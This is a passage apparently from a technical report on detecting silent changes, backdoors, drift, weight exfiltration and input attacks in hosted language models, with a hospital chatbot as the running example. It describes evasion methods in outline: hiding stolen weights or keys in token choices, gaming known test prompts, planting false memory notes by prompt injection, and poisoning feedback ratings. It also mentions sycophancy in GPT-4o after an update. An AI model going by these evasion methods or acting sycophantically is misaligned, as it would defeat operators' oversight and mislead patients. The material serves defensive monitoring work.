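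Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but they are fairly common in practice because servers round the scores and the scores vary slightly from run to run. To find them, the tester sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps any prompt that gets more than one first token. Finding each of these border inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints. The tester then samples each one 50 times as a reference. A later check samples five border inputs three times each and measures how far the mix of tokens has moved from the reference.

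The method uses several inputs because a single input would cause too many false alarms. In a simplified case, one border input is tied between two tokens and sampled three times. An unchanged model gives three identical answers one time in four, since each token has a one in eight chance of appearing all three times. If the alarm instead requires three identical answers on each of five independent inputs, an unchanged model triggers it only (1/4)⁵ of the time, or 1 in 1,024. If an alteration has broken all five ties, every input gives three identical answers and the alarm always sounds.

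An alarm that required only four of the five inputs to be unanimous would catch more partial changes, but would give a false alarm in 1 test out of 64. Even requiring all five would give eight or nine false alarms a year if the hospital tested every hour. These figures assume that the inputs are independent, which may not be fully true, because a burst of traffic can affect the rounding for all of them at once.

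On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, close to the result for log probability tracking, at a cost of $2.20 a year. Its AUC was 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

### Ranking answers against a local copy

If a test repeats an odd prompt, such as the letter "x", a provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the prompt and pass it to the old model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using prompts from real conversations and sending each one only once, but it requires the tester to have a trusted copy of the model.

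For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy. To score an answer, the tester finds each token's position in the local model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely, and averages the logarithms of those positions. An answer full of unlikely tokens therefore gets a high score. The tester then ranks the endpoint's score against the 100 local scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and breaks ties at random.

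If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so the 100 fractions should spread evenly. If it serves a model that picks stranger words, they may bunch near 1. A standard formula, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, adds up the squared gaps between the sorted fractions and evenly spaced values. A large total means the models differ.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends only some requests to an altered model, and averaged the test's power over every share from none to all. This average is a different measure from the AUC used for TinyChange. The test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 against hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, but only between 0.39 and 0.64 against models quantised to 4 bits. It hardly worked on 8-bit versions of two of the three models. Edits like those made to Grok may therefore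 be among the easier changes to detect, at least when they affect most answers.

The test was also less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. One commercial endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and made the MMD test flag the endpoint every time. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test flagged the endpoint in only 21 per cent of trials.

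### Access, cost and accuracy

The costs in the table are for hourly monitoring of one endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | What the endpoint must return | What the tester compares it with | New answers per test | AUC on TinyChange | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Earlier answers or a trusted copy | 250, up to 50 tokens each | 0.670 | $146 |
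| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | Earlier answers | 10, one token each | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs (B3IT) | First token, at low temperature | Earlier answers | 15, one token each | 0.9, on the extended version | $2.20 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text | A local copy of the model | 100, up to 30 tokens each | Not tested | Not reported |

The prices cover different amounts of testing. At GPT-4.1's rates, $0.14 pays for about one single-token request an hour, so collecting ten new answers takes ten hours. The $2.20 for border inputs pays for all 15 requests every hour. Running a complete log probability test every hour would cost about $1.40, which is still trivial for a hospital.

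The choice of method will usually depend on the tester's access to the model. Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on as many as 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched, although some of these needed extra tokens so that the model could reason first. Two other endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the first token could not be seen. The rank-based test suits models with published weights, but is no use to a customer whose provider keeps the weights secret.

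In all four methods, the tester supplies the prompts, so a hospital can watch for sudden changes without reading or storing its patients' conversations. This avoids the usual conflict between security and privacy, but only for changes that also affect the model's responses to the test prompts.

### What the tests found on commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies serving Meta's Llama models. They found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by Meta's published weights. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from Meta's model as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. These results show differences between providers, which need not come from a sudden change. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

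The largest study of changes over time, by Chauvin and colleagues, used log probabilities. They queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They had no independent record of actual changes to check these against. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two said they could not share details.

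To avoid false alarms, the study counted a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded 1. An average shift of 1 in log probability means that typical probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, so most of the 37 changes were probably real and large, though not necessarily harmful. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed, most likely because the provider made a superficial change to how it turned tokens into text. Because the threshold was strict, the study would have missed most of the subtle changes that the method can detect in the laboratory.

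The same study found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. One of these endpoints served a dated version of GPT-4o for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints in two months. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that most new fingerprints reflect server changes that hardly affect the model's answers.

Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found 8 changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Two of the other changes may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

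The border-input study found eight changes in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the log probability study. It monitored cheaper endpoints and used a looser threshold, so the difference is weak evidence that changes are becoming more common. It also counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it would not have counted one as short as the July update to Grok, which xAI reversed in 16 hours.

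### Recomputing answers on a trusted copy

An operator with the weights can check individual answers by computing them again. Many servers choose a token by adding a random amount to each token's score and taking the highest total, so recomputing an answer can give a different result. In Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, the server and the verifier share the seed, a number from which the server generates its random numbers. A verifier with the same weights and prompt can then compute the same totals and should pick the same token. In tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched.

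When the tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the served token's total fell below the winning token's. Rounding usually produces small gaps between tokens that were nearly tied, while a different model produces larger and more frequent gaps. Averaged over 300 tokens, the gaps separated a 4-bit model from the original with an AUC above 0.999. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. Checking is faster than generating because the verifier can process the whole answer at once instead of token by token. An operator also needs to check only a random sample.

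Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug that picked 1 per cent of tokens at random from the few most likely, ignoring the model's scores. This resembles the fault that made Claude's servers choose wrong tokens in 2025. Token-DiFR found the bug easily in one model. In another, running on a mixture of chips, the basic version missed the mildest form of the bug. Only a version that gave more weight to rare, large gaps could detect it.

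*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method that checks a model's internal states instead of its tokens. The provider saves a compact record of the model's largest internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the verifier recomputes those values. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues dispute part of this result, saying the method's single threshold fails on small changes such as quantisation. They also note that a dishonest provider could write any text and then compute a valid record for it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to train a model partly on untrusted computers. Its validators could check work up to 100 times faster than the computers produced it. They could also check answers at random, so that nobody knew which ones would be examined.

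The hospital cannot use either method on a model whose weights are secret, but the model's provider can. To check real traffic, the provider's verifier needs access to real prompts and answers, which brings back the privacy problem that test prompts avoid. The provider could reduce this problem by checking a sample of answers as it sends them and storing only the scores.

### Weights leaving through the answers

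Recomputation can also expose the theft of a model's weights. An intruder who controls a model server may be unable to copy the weights out directly, because the network blocks large transfers. But the server has to send answers to users. Where several next tokens are plausible, the intruder can choose among them to encode the weights in text that still reads normally, and an accomplice who receives the answers can decode them.

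Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose recomputing a model's answers on a separate, trusted server. Most tokens then have only one valid choice, and an intruder can hide information only where rounding might have changed the result. In their tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the information an intruder could send undetected to less than 0.5 per cent of the original amount. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

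Turning this into an alarm is harder. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested an alarm that sounds at the first token the earlier scheme classes as dangerous. Over runs of 250 answers, it went off in at least 98 per cent of harmless runs. It also missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed. The false alarms are again caused by rounding. Depending on the model, between 41 and 87 per cent of harmless answers contained at least one token that did not match.

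Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had much better results when they added up evidence across answers with a sequential test, which an operator can check after every answer without raising the overall false alarm rate. The test caught every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on harmless traffic. An intruder who knew the seed could still hide in the near-ties by leaking slowly. On one model, a leak of 0.03 bits per token went unnoticed for 250 answers. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, or roughly 30 answers. The method therefore protects the weights much better than it protects small secrets on the same server.

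### Finding the cause

None of the statistical tests identifies the cause of a change. A new chip, a cheaper version of the model and an intruder's edit can all trigger the same alarm. The hospital could narrow down the cause by sending its test prompts both directly to the provider's endpoint and through its own chatbot with the full system prompt. If only the chatbot's answers changed, the cause is probably in the hospital's own software or instructions. If both sets of answers changed, the hospital has to ask the provider.

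The hospital also needs to know whether the change matters to patients, which a shift in the reply to "x" doesn't show. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) suggest that deployers write down how the model must behave, group their tests by type of risk, and block an update that fails any group. In exploratory trials on several model versions, targeted tests found declines that overall scores had missed. The hospital might use one group of tests to check that the chatbot never suggests a dose, and another to check that it sends people with chest pain to emergency care.

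If the hospital accepts the change, it needs a new reference sample, and perhaps new border inputs, because the old ones may no longer produce ties. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids the search for border inputs by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint.

### Changes that the tests can miss

A fault that affects few requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, may affect no test prompts, or too few to shift an average.

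Backdoors are harder to detect, and success depends largely on when the attacker adds one. If someone fine-tunes a backdoor into a model that the hospital is already watching, the training may disturb the weights enough to alter the reply to an unrelated prompt, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A very light LoRA update might not change the reply. If the backdoor was there when the hospital took its reference sample, both samples come from the same compromised model and the test finds no difference. An attacker could also leave the model unchanged and add a rule to the serving software that swaps in another model when a certain phrase appears, which the test prompts would never trigger.

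An operator who has a model's weights from before and after an update can compare them. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a one-page summary of how an update changed a model's weights and a brief on what the update was supposed to do. GPT-6 Astra then estimates the probability that the update changed where the model's code sends data, what it sends, or what it trusts. This method doesn't require anyone to type a backdoor's trigger, but customers who can only reach the model through an endpoint can't use it.

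A provider that wants to hide a change can also tune the new model to give the old answers to prompts it knows are tests. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping one set of test prompts public, so that others can repeat the check, and a second set secret, with the tester replacing the secret prompts from time to time. If the answers to the secret prompts change but the answers to the public ones do not, the provider may have prepared for the test.

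## How can a gradual change be detected and told apart from natural drift?

Comparing this week's answers with last week's works well when a provider replaces a model overnight, but a change that takes six months may not be visible between any two consecutive weeks. Over six months, patients can also start asking about different illnesses and doctors can revise their advice, so an operator that notices a change has to work out whether it comes from an attack, a fault or ordinary changes like these.

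### Inputs, right answers and the model

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of detection methods, uses the term virtual drift for changes in the inputs and real drift for changes in the right answers. A flu season that fills the hospital's chatbot with questions about fever causes virtual drift, because the right answer to each question stays the same. Real drift would occur if the health service lowered the age at which it offers a cancer screening test from 60 to 50. A 55-year-old who asks about the test should then get a different answer, and a chatbot that repeats last month's answer would be wrong even though nothing in it has changed.

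Sometimes only the model changes. For example, it might send fewer patients with chest pain to emergency care after the provider retrains it on recent conversations.

The survey also sorts drift by its timing. Abrupt drift happens all at once, incremental drift passes smoothly through intermediate states, and recurring drift brings back an old pattern, as flu does each winter. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist while the new one becomes more common. A chatbot's answers would change in this way if its provider moved 5 per cent of requests to a new model, then 20 per cent, then all of them.

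### How slow poisoning can resemble drift

An attacker can spread poisoning over weeks so that each step looks like ordinary variation. Screening requests one at a time may not stop this, because each request can be harmless on its own.

An attacker could try to change a model gradually through user feedback. Some providers ask users to rate answers and train later versions of a model on the ratings. An attacker with a few hundred accounts could praise answers that recommend a particular supplement, and each new version might then recommend it slightly more often. Feedback can also cause problems without an attacker, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update in April 2025. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that OpenAI said the update gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and that the company reversed it within four days. The case shows that approval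 signals can change a widely used model, but it doesn't show that outsiders could steer the change.

Some assistants also store notes about a user for later conversations. A prompt injection could plant a false note, for example that a patient has no allergies, and the assistant's answers to that patient would change from then on. Someone reading the logs might think the patient's circumstances had changed.

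If the chatbot looks up leaflets before it answers, anyone who can edit the leaflets can change its advice one sentence at a time. Such edits look like a real change in the correct advice, because hospitals do revise their leaflets. False notes and edited leaflets don't change the model's weights, so a hash of the weights would still match.

Statistical tests have trouble detecting poisoning that affects few cases. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) measured this in a panel of language models in which a member turns hostile. When hostile behaviour filled a fifth of the period under test, the drift score was more than twice the normal noise level. When it filled a tenth, the score was 0.036 against a noise level of 0.033, so the test could easily miss the change.

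Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, found a similar limit in much larger data. They injected artificial drift into 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. Their best test caught 80.4 per cent of strong drift with a false alarm rate of 3.2 per cent, but it could not reliably detect drift that flipped 0.57 per cent or less of the tracked values. A simpler test that checked one column at a time always raised an alarm, even when the data had not changed, because columns resembling identification numbers always differed between the samples.

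### Recent and distant references

A drift detector compares a recent window of data with a reference window, which in the simplest case is the one just before it. Suppose the chatbot handles 1,000 conversations a week and sends 20 per cent of them to emergency care, and edited leaflets lower this share by half a percentage point every week. The difference between two weekly figures has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points by chance alone, so a drop of 0.5 points is hard to distinguish from normal variation. A test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would flag the drop in about 6 per cent of weeks. After 20 weeks, the share would have halved, but the test would probably have raised about one alarm, roughly the same number as if nothing had changed.

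Comparing every week with the first is much more sensitive. By week ten, the gap is 5 points, nearly three standard deviations, and the test would probably detect it.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reports that small windows are good at catching sudden drift but can miss gradual change, while large ones can miss rapid drift. Leaving a gap between the two windows being compared can give a slow change time to add up. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) describes a method that does this, but cautions that the right gap is hard to choose and that a poor choice misses some drifts.

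A fixed reference becomes outdated as normal use changes. A flu season could shift the referral share by 5 points without any attack, setting off the alarm every winter. If the hospital gradually extended the chatbot to new services, the alarm might never stop. Staff would learn to ignore it, which would help an attacker who works slowly. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier removes some of the seasonal effect but none of a long-term trend.

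Operators can use both kinds of reference. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software, recommends in *Set up Drift Monitors* comparing current data with a moving window of recent data to detect sudden drift, and with the model's training data to detect gradual drift. The hospital doesn't have its provider's training data, but it could keep a sample from the first weeks after it approved the chatbot and compare against that instead.

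### Test prompts alongside live traffic

Two references show how fast something changed, but not what changed. To find that out, the hospital can send the chatbot the same test prompts every day. Because these prompts stay the same even when patients' questions change, a lasting change in the answers to them must come from the chatbot or something it relies on.

| Patients' questions | Answers to test prompts | Likely explanation | What to check next |
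|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Patients are asking about different things | Whether the new questions come from many accounts |
| Same | Changed | Someone changed the model, system prompt, documents or software | The hospital's record of changes, then the provider |
| Changed | Changed | Two separate changes, or an update that altered how people use the chatbot | Which change came first |
| Same | Same, but complaints are rising | The right answers changed, or the fault affects cases that the test prompts don't cover | Whether the expected answers are still right |

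The last row is easy to overlook because a test prompt about cancer screening would keep passing after the age limit changed, until a clinician corrected the expected answer.

The hospital can check whether a change comes from the documents or the model by running the test prompts twice, once with the live leaflets and once with a frozen copy. If only the answers based on the live leaflets changed, the leaflets are probably the cause. Test prompts can't reveal a false note in a patient's stored memory, because the test account has its own memory. The operator would have to inspect the stored notes directly, which is easier if each one includes a record of the message or web page it came from.

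Monitoring patients' questions for drift does not always require keeping their text. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that compares structured descriptions of queries instead, and that runs in an application with hundreds of millions of users. An attacker whose prompts fit the usual descriptions could still go undetected.

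*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how small a change a fixed set of questions can detect. One set had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would turn down resources or influence that its task did not need. Kaplan asked every model the whole set twice to see how much the results varied when nothing had changed. Two of the 40 comparisons showed a difference that looked significant, as expected with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. The set could reliably detect a shift of about 3 percentage points in a model that reasoned before answering, and of 6.5 to 11 points in models that did not. Detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many questions.

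Kaplan then fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical answers, making a known share of them subtly harmful. One model, trained on a set in which 75 per cent of the answers were harmful, behaved almost exactly like a version trained only on correct answers, as long as it reasoned first. With its reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. When 25 per cent of the answers were harmful, the drop without reasoning was about 5 points, less than the 8 points that could be reliably detected with the questions used.

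These were small models that Kaplan had deliberately altered, so the figures may not apply to large commercial ones. But the results are a good reason for operators to run test prompts with reasoning both on and off, especially if they might later turn it off to save money. Operators should also track each type of behaviour separately. In an early trial, Kaplan's average over seven types did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted.

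### Adding up small deviations

A daily test score is noisy, and one slightly unusual day proves little. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until chance is an unlikely explanation. It first expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from the usual mean:

y = (score − usual mean) ÷ usual standard deviation

It then updates a running sum, which starts at zero and never falls below it:

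C = the larger of 0 and (previous C + y − k)

The alarm sounds when C exceeds a threshold, h. A second sum, with −y in place of y, watches for falls.

The operator sets k to half the shift it most wants to catch. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a CUSUM with this k detects such a shift faster than any other CUSUM with the same interval between false alarms. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5. Before the shift, y averages 0, so the sum tends to fall by 0.5 at each step and stays near zero. After the shift, y averages 1 and the sum tends to rise by 0.5 at each step, so with h set to 5, the alarm should take about ten observations.

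*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter on industrial quality control, uses simulated data with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The mean rises to about 56.5 after the seventh observation, when the sum is 0.14.

| Observation | y | Calculation | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.95 | 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.59 + 1.89 − 0.5 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 2.98 + 1.86 − 0.5 | 4.34 |
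| 11 | 1.14 | 4.34 + 1.14 − 0.5 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 4.98 + 1.43 − 0.5 | 5.91 |

The alarm sounds at observation 12, the fifth after the change. An alarm set at three standard deviations would not have sounded, because no single value came close to that threshold.

The chapter also gives the average number of observations before each method sounds an alarm:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma threshold | CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
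|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With one score a day, CUSUM would detect a shift of one standard deviation in about ten days, compared with six weeks for the three-sigma threshold. It would give a false alarm about every 15 months, while the threshold would give one about once a year. CUSUM is slightly slower to detect large shifts, so operators often run both.

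These averages assume a sudden shift, but the sum also grows during a slow one. If the mean moves by 0.05 standard deviations a day and there is no noise, the sum starts to rise after day 10 and passes 5 on day 24, when the mean has moved 1.2 standard deviations.

The averages also rest on the assumptions that scores are independent and that the operator knows their usual mean and spread. Live traffic often violates these assumptions because its mean score changes with the seasons. CUSUM compares each score with a fixed mean, so it is better suited to scores on test prompts.

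### Betting against an unchanged model

CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing ever changes. E-values let an operator limit the chance of ever getting a false alarm, however often the operator checks. An e-value is a number that works like the return on a bet. It is never negative, and it averages at most 1 when nothing has changed.

Suppose the chatbot has answered a test prompt "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, and the hospital suspects that it now answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time. The hospital starts with an imaginary £1 and multiplies its total by 1.6 (0.8 ÷ 0.5) after each "yes" and by 0.4 (0.2 ÷ 0.5) after each "no". If the chatbot has not changed, the average multiplier is (1.6 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 1, so the hospital cannot expect to gain.

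If nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses this as an alarm rule. With α at 5 per cent, the alarm sounds at £20, which the hospital would reach after seven "yes" answers in a row. The hospital can check its money after every answer, because the limit covers all future checks together.

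A poor guess about the change can make the test miss it. If the hospital bets on 80 per cent but the chatbot now says "yes" 55 per cent of the time, the hospital typically loses about 14 per cent of its money with each answer, even though the chatbot has changed. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses the same two percentages to illustrate this problem.

The method in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) trains a small neural network to bet based on the answers seen so far, instead of relying on a fixed guess. The operator can set a tolerance so that trivial differences do not add up and trigger an alarm. But the method sends every prompt to both the old and new models, so it works only while the old one is still available.

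### Behavioural fingerprints

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* applies e-values to hosted models. Its system, Stability Monitor, typically fingerprints an endpoint every few hours by sending 800 short requests drawn from a fixed set of prompts. It converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each prompt, it then compares the new embeddings with those from a baseline fingerprint by computing an energy distance. This works like the MMD in Gao and colleagues' test, but measures how far apart the answers are instead of how many tokens they share. The system adds up the distances for all prompts and uses a permutation test to find the probability of such a total arising by chance. It combines these probabilities over time using e-values. When the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

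The researchers tested the system on a model they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour. When they switched to a different model family, a newer version, or different serving software or quantisation, the system detected the change at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, evidently because such a small change could be detected only by combining evidence from several comparisons.

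All of these changes were sudden, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about slow ones. Moving the baseline after every alarm could also let a model change a lot through small, accepted steps. An operator should therefore keep the first fingerprint and sometimes compare new ones with it, and do the same with the references for log probability tracking and border inputs.

Every comparison uses the same baseline until the next alarm, so an unusual baseline will tend to make all the later comparisons look like evidence of a change. Multiplying their evidence as if each were a fresh bet could then cause more false alarms than the theorem allows.

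In November 2025, the system monitored several providers of Moonshot's Kimi-K2 model. It found no changes on Moonshot's own endpoint, but nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint registered as a change. If an attacker altered an endpoint that varies this much, the malicious change would be hard to distinguish from the other alarms. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that a change flagged by the system was a move to different hardware after a machine failed.

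Changes can also affect behaviour that short prompts don't test. Kaplan describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two measurements can't show whether this happened gradually or all at once.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

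An earlier study shows how easily a test can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, partly by asking them whether numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the first results, in which GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June. Many users already believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and took the study as confirmation.

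In a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Both versions usually skipped the divisions needed to check. GPT-4's behavior had changed, but they saw no evidence that it had lost an ability.

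Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June. The June version called nearly every number composite, and doing so for all of them would have scored 50 per cent. The March version recognised about 70 per cent of the composites, far more than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, probably because they had left out numbers with factors below 30, which are the easiest to spot. The June version had also mostly stopped reasoning in writing. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, although the prompt asked it to think step by step.

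The programming results support the critics' distinction between habits and abilities. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as code fell from 52 to 10 per cent, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its programs. With the extra text removed, the share of correct programs instead rose from 52 to 70 per cent. An operator whose software ran the code directly would still have had a broken service.

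The study compared two dated versions of GPT-4, so it does not show gradual change, but it does show why the correct answer should vary across test prompts. If a hospital's test questions all described emergencies, a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would get a perfect score.

### Finding where a change is concentrated

After an alarm, the operator has to find which records changed. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* describes a technique in which the operator labels older records "old" and recent ones "new", then trains a program to tell them apart. If the program does better than chance on records it has not seen, something has changed, and the features it relies on suggest where to look. The operator should leave out dates and serial numbers, because they would reveal which records are new even if nothing else had changed.

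Checking for version changes is a sensible first step because it is quick. If answers changed for all accounts when a new model or system prompt went live, the update probably caused the change. An attack is still possible, because the update may have been unauthorised or the provider may have trained the new model on poisoned feedback.

The operator can then check which accounts the change comes from. A flu season brings similar questions from many unrelated patients. If 2 per cent of accounts, most of them new, gave 60 per cent of the ratings in favour of one supplement, an attack would be a more likely explanation. A careful attacker could spread the ratings over thousands of accounts, so an even spread is only weak evidence of natural drift.

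An operator can recognise some natural drift by comparing the topics of conversations with outside events. For example, questions about fever should rise and fall with local flu cases. A change in the advice about a single product that no new medical guidance explains is more suspicious, particularly if somebody profits from it.

Finally, the operator should trace the changed answers to the documents, stored notes or feedback behind them. It can remove a suspect source from a test copy of the system and run the test prompts again. If the old answers return, the source caused the change, and its edit history may show whether a clinician, a faulty import or an intruder altered it. The hospital can test its own leaflets this way, but it needs the provider's help to test for poisoned feedback, because only the provider can retrain the model without the suspect ratings.

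## How can attacks be recognised in the inputs?

Many attacks leave the model's weights, system prompt and answers to test prompts unchanged. For example, a web page may carry a prompt injection, or a customer may copy a model by asking it millions of questions. The operator has to find these attacks in what people and tools send to the model. Some are visible in a single request, but others consist of many requests that each look harmless.

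### Unusual and altered inputs

The simplest check looks for inputs unlike those the operator expects (out-of-distribution inputs). For a fraud detector, this can be a rule that rejects a negative payment or a date in the future. For text, the operator can convert each prompt into an embedding and measure its distance from the nearest prompts in a sample of normal traffic. If a hospital sets the threshold so that 1 in 1,000 normal prompts exceeds it, a request to write a computer program will probably stand out among questions about appointments, but so will a question in Welsh from a patient who needs help. A polite request for another patient's appointment time may look entirely normal. The distance measures how unusual a prompt is, which is only loosely related to whether it is hostile.

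NCSC uses the term evasion attack for an input designed to make a model fail. With images, an attacker can change pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the model mistakes one object for another. One check runs the model twice, on the submitted image and on a slightly blurred copy. An ordinary photograph should get the same answer both times, but blurring often stops a finely tuned alteration from working.

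NCSC and CISA also mention inputs that exploit data preparation steps such as cropping and resizing. Image models usually accept only small pictures, so software shrinks each upload first, and an attacker can make a picture that looks different once shrunk. An operator should therefore check the shrunken version, because that is what the model receives.

Some attacks on language models add a string of characters that a search program found by trial and error. These strings are often gibberish, and a small language model can detect them by how improbable they are. The usual measure is perplexity:

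perplexity = e^(−average log probability per token)

If the small model gives each token of a normal sentence a probability of about 1 in 20, the sentence's perplexity is about 20. A string whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 5,000 has a perplexity of 5,000. Drug codes and bad spelling also have high perplexity, and the measure does not help detect attacks written in ordinary prose.

### Classifiers, judges and probes

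To catch an attack in ordinary prose, a detector has to respond to what the text means. One option is a trained classifier, usually a small model that gives a text a score between 0 and 1. Its developers give it thousands of examples labelled harmful or harmless and adjust its weights until the harmful ones score high.

Anthropic uses classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares an older system, which assessed prompts and answers separately, with a classifier that assesses each answer together with its prompt. Testers who tried to get information about weapons found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four in the new system, so this comparison alone is weak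 evidence of an improvement.

Another option is a judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to assess a request. It needs no special training, and an operator can change what it looks for by rewriting the instructions. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post, argues that recognising misuse is itself an ability, so stronger general models should be better at it.

Anthropic now has Claude judge its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude returns the kind of harm involved, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 per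 cent of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they exclude any misuse that both missed. The method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

A probe works on the model's internal states, also called activations, instead of its text. For each token, a linear probe multiplies each activation x by a learned weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a score:

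z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A total of −4 gives a score of 0.02, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

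The probe scores every token, and the developer has to decide how to combine the scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that this choice greatly affected how well probes trained at Google DeepMind detected requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of attacks in very long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens barely change the average. A more elaborate probe, which averaged over ten tokens at a time and kept the highest result, missed 3 per cent.

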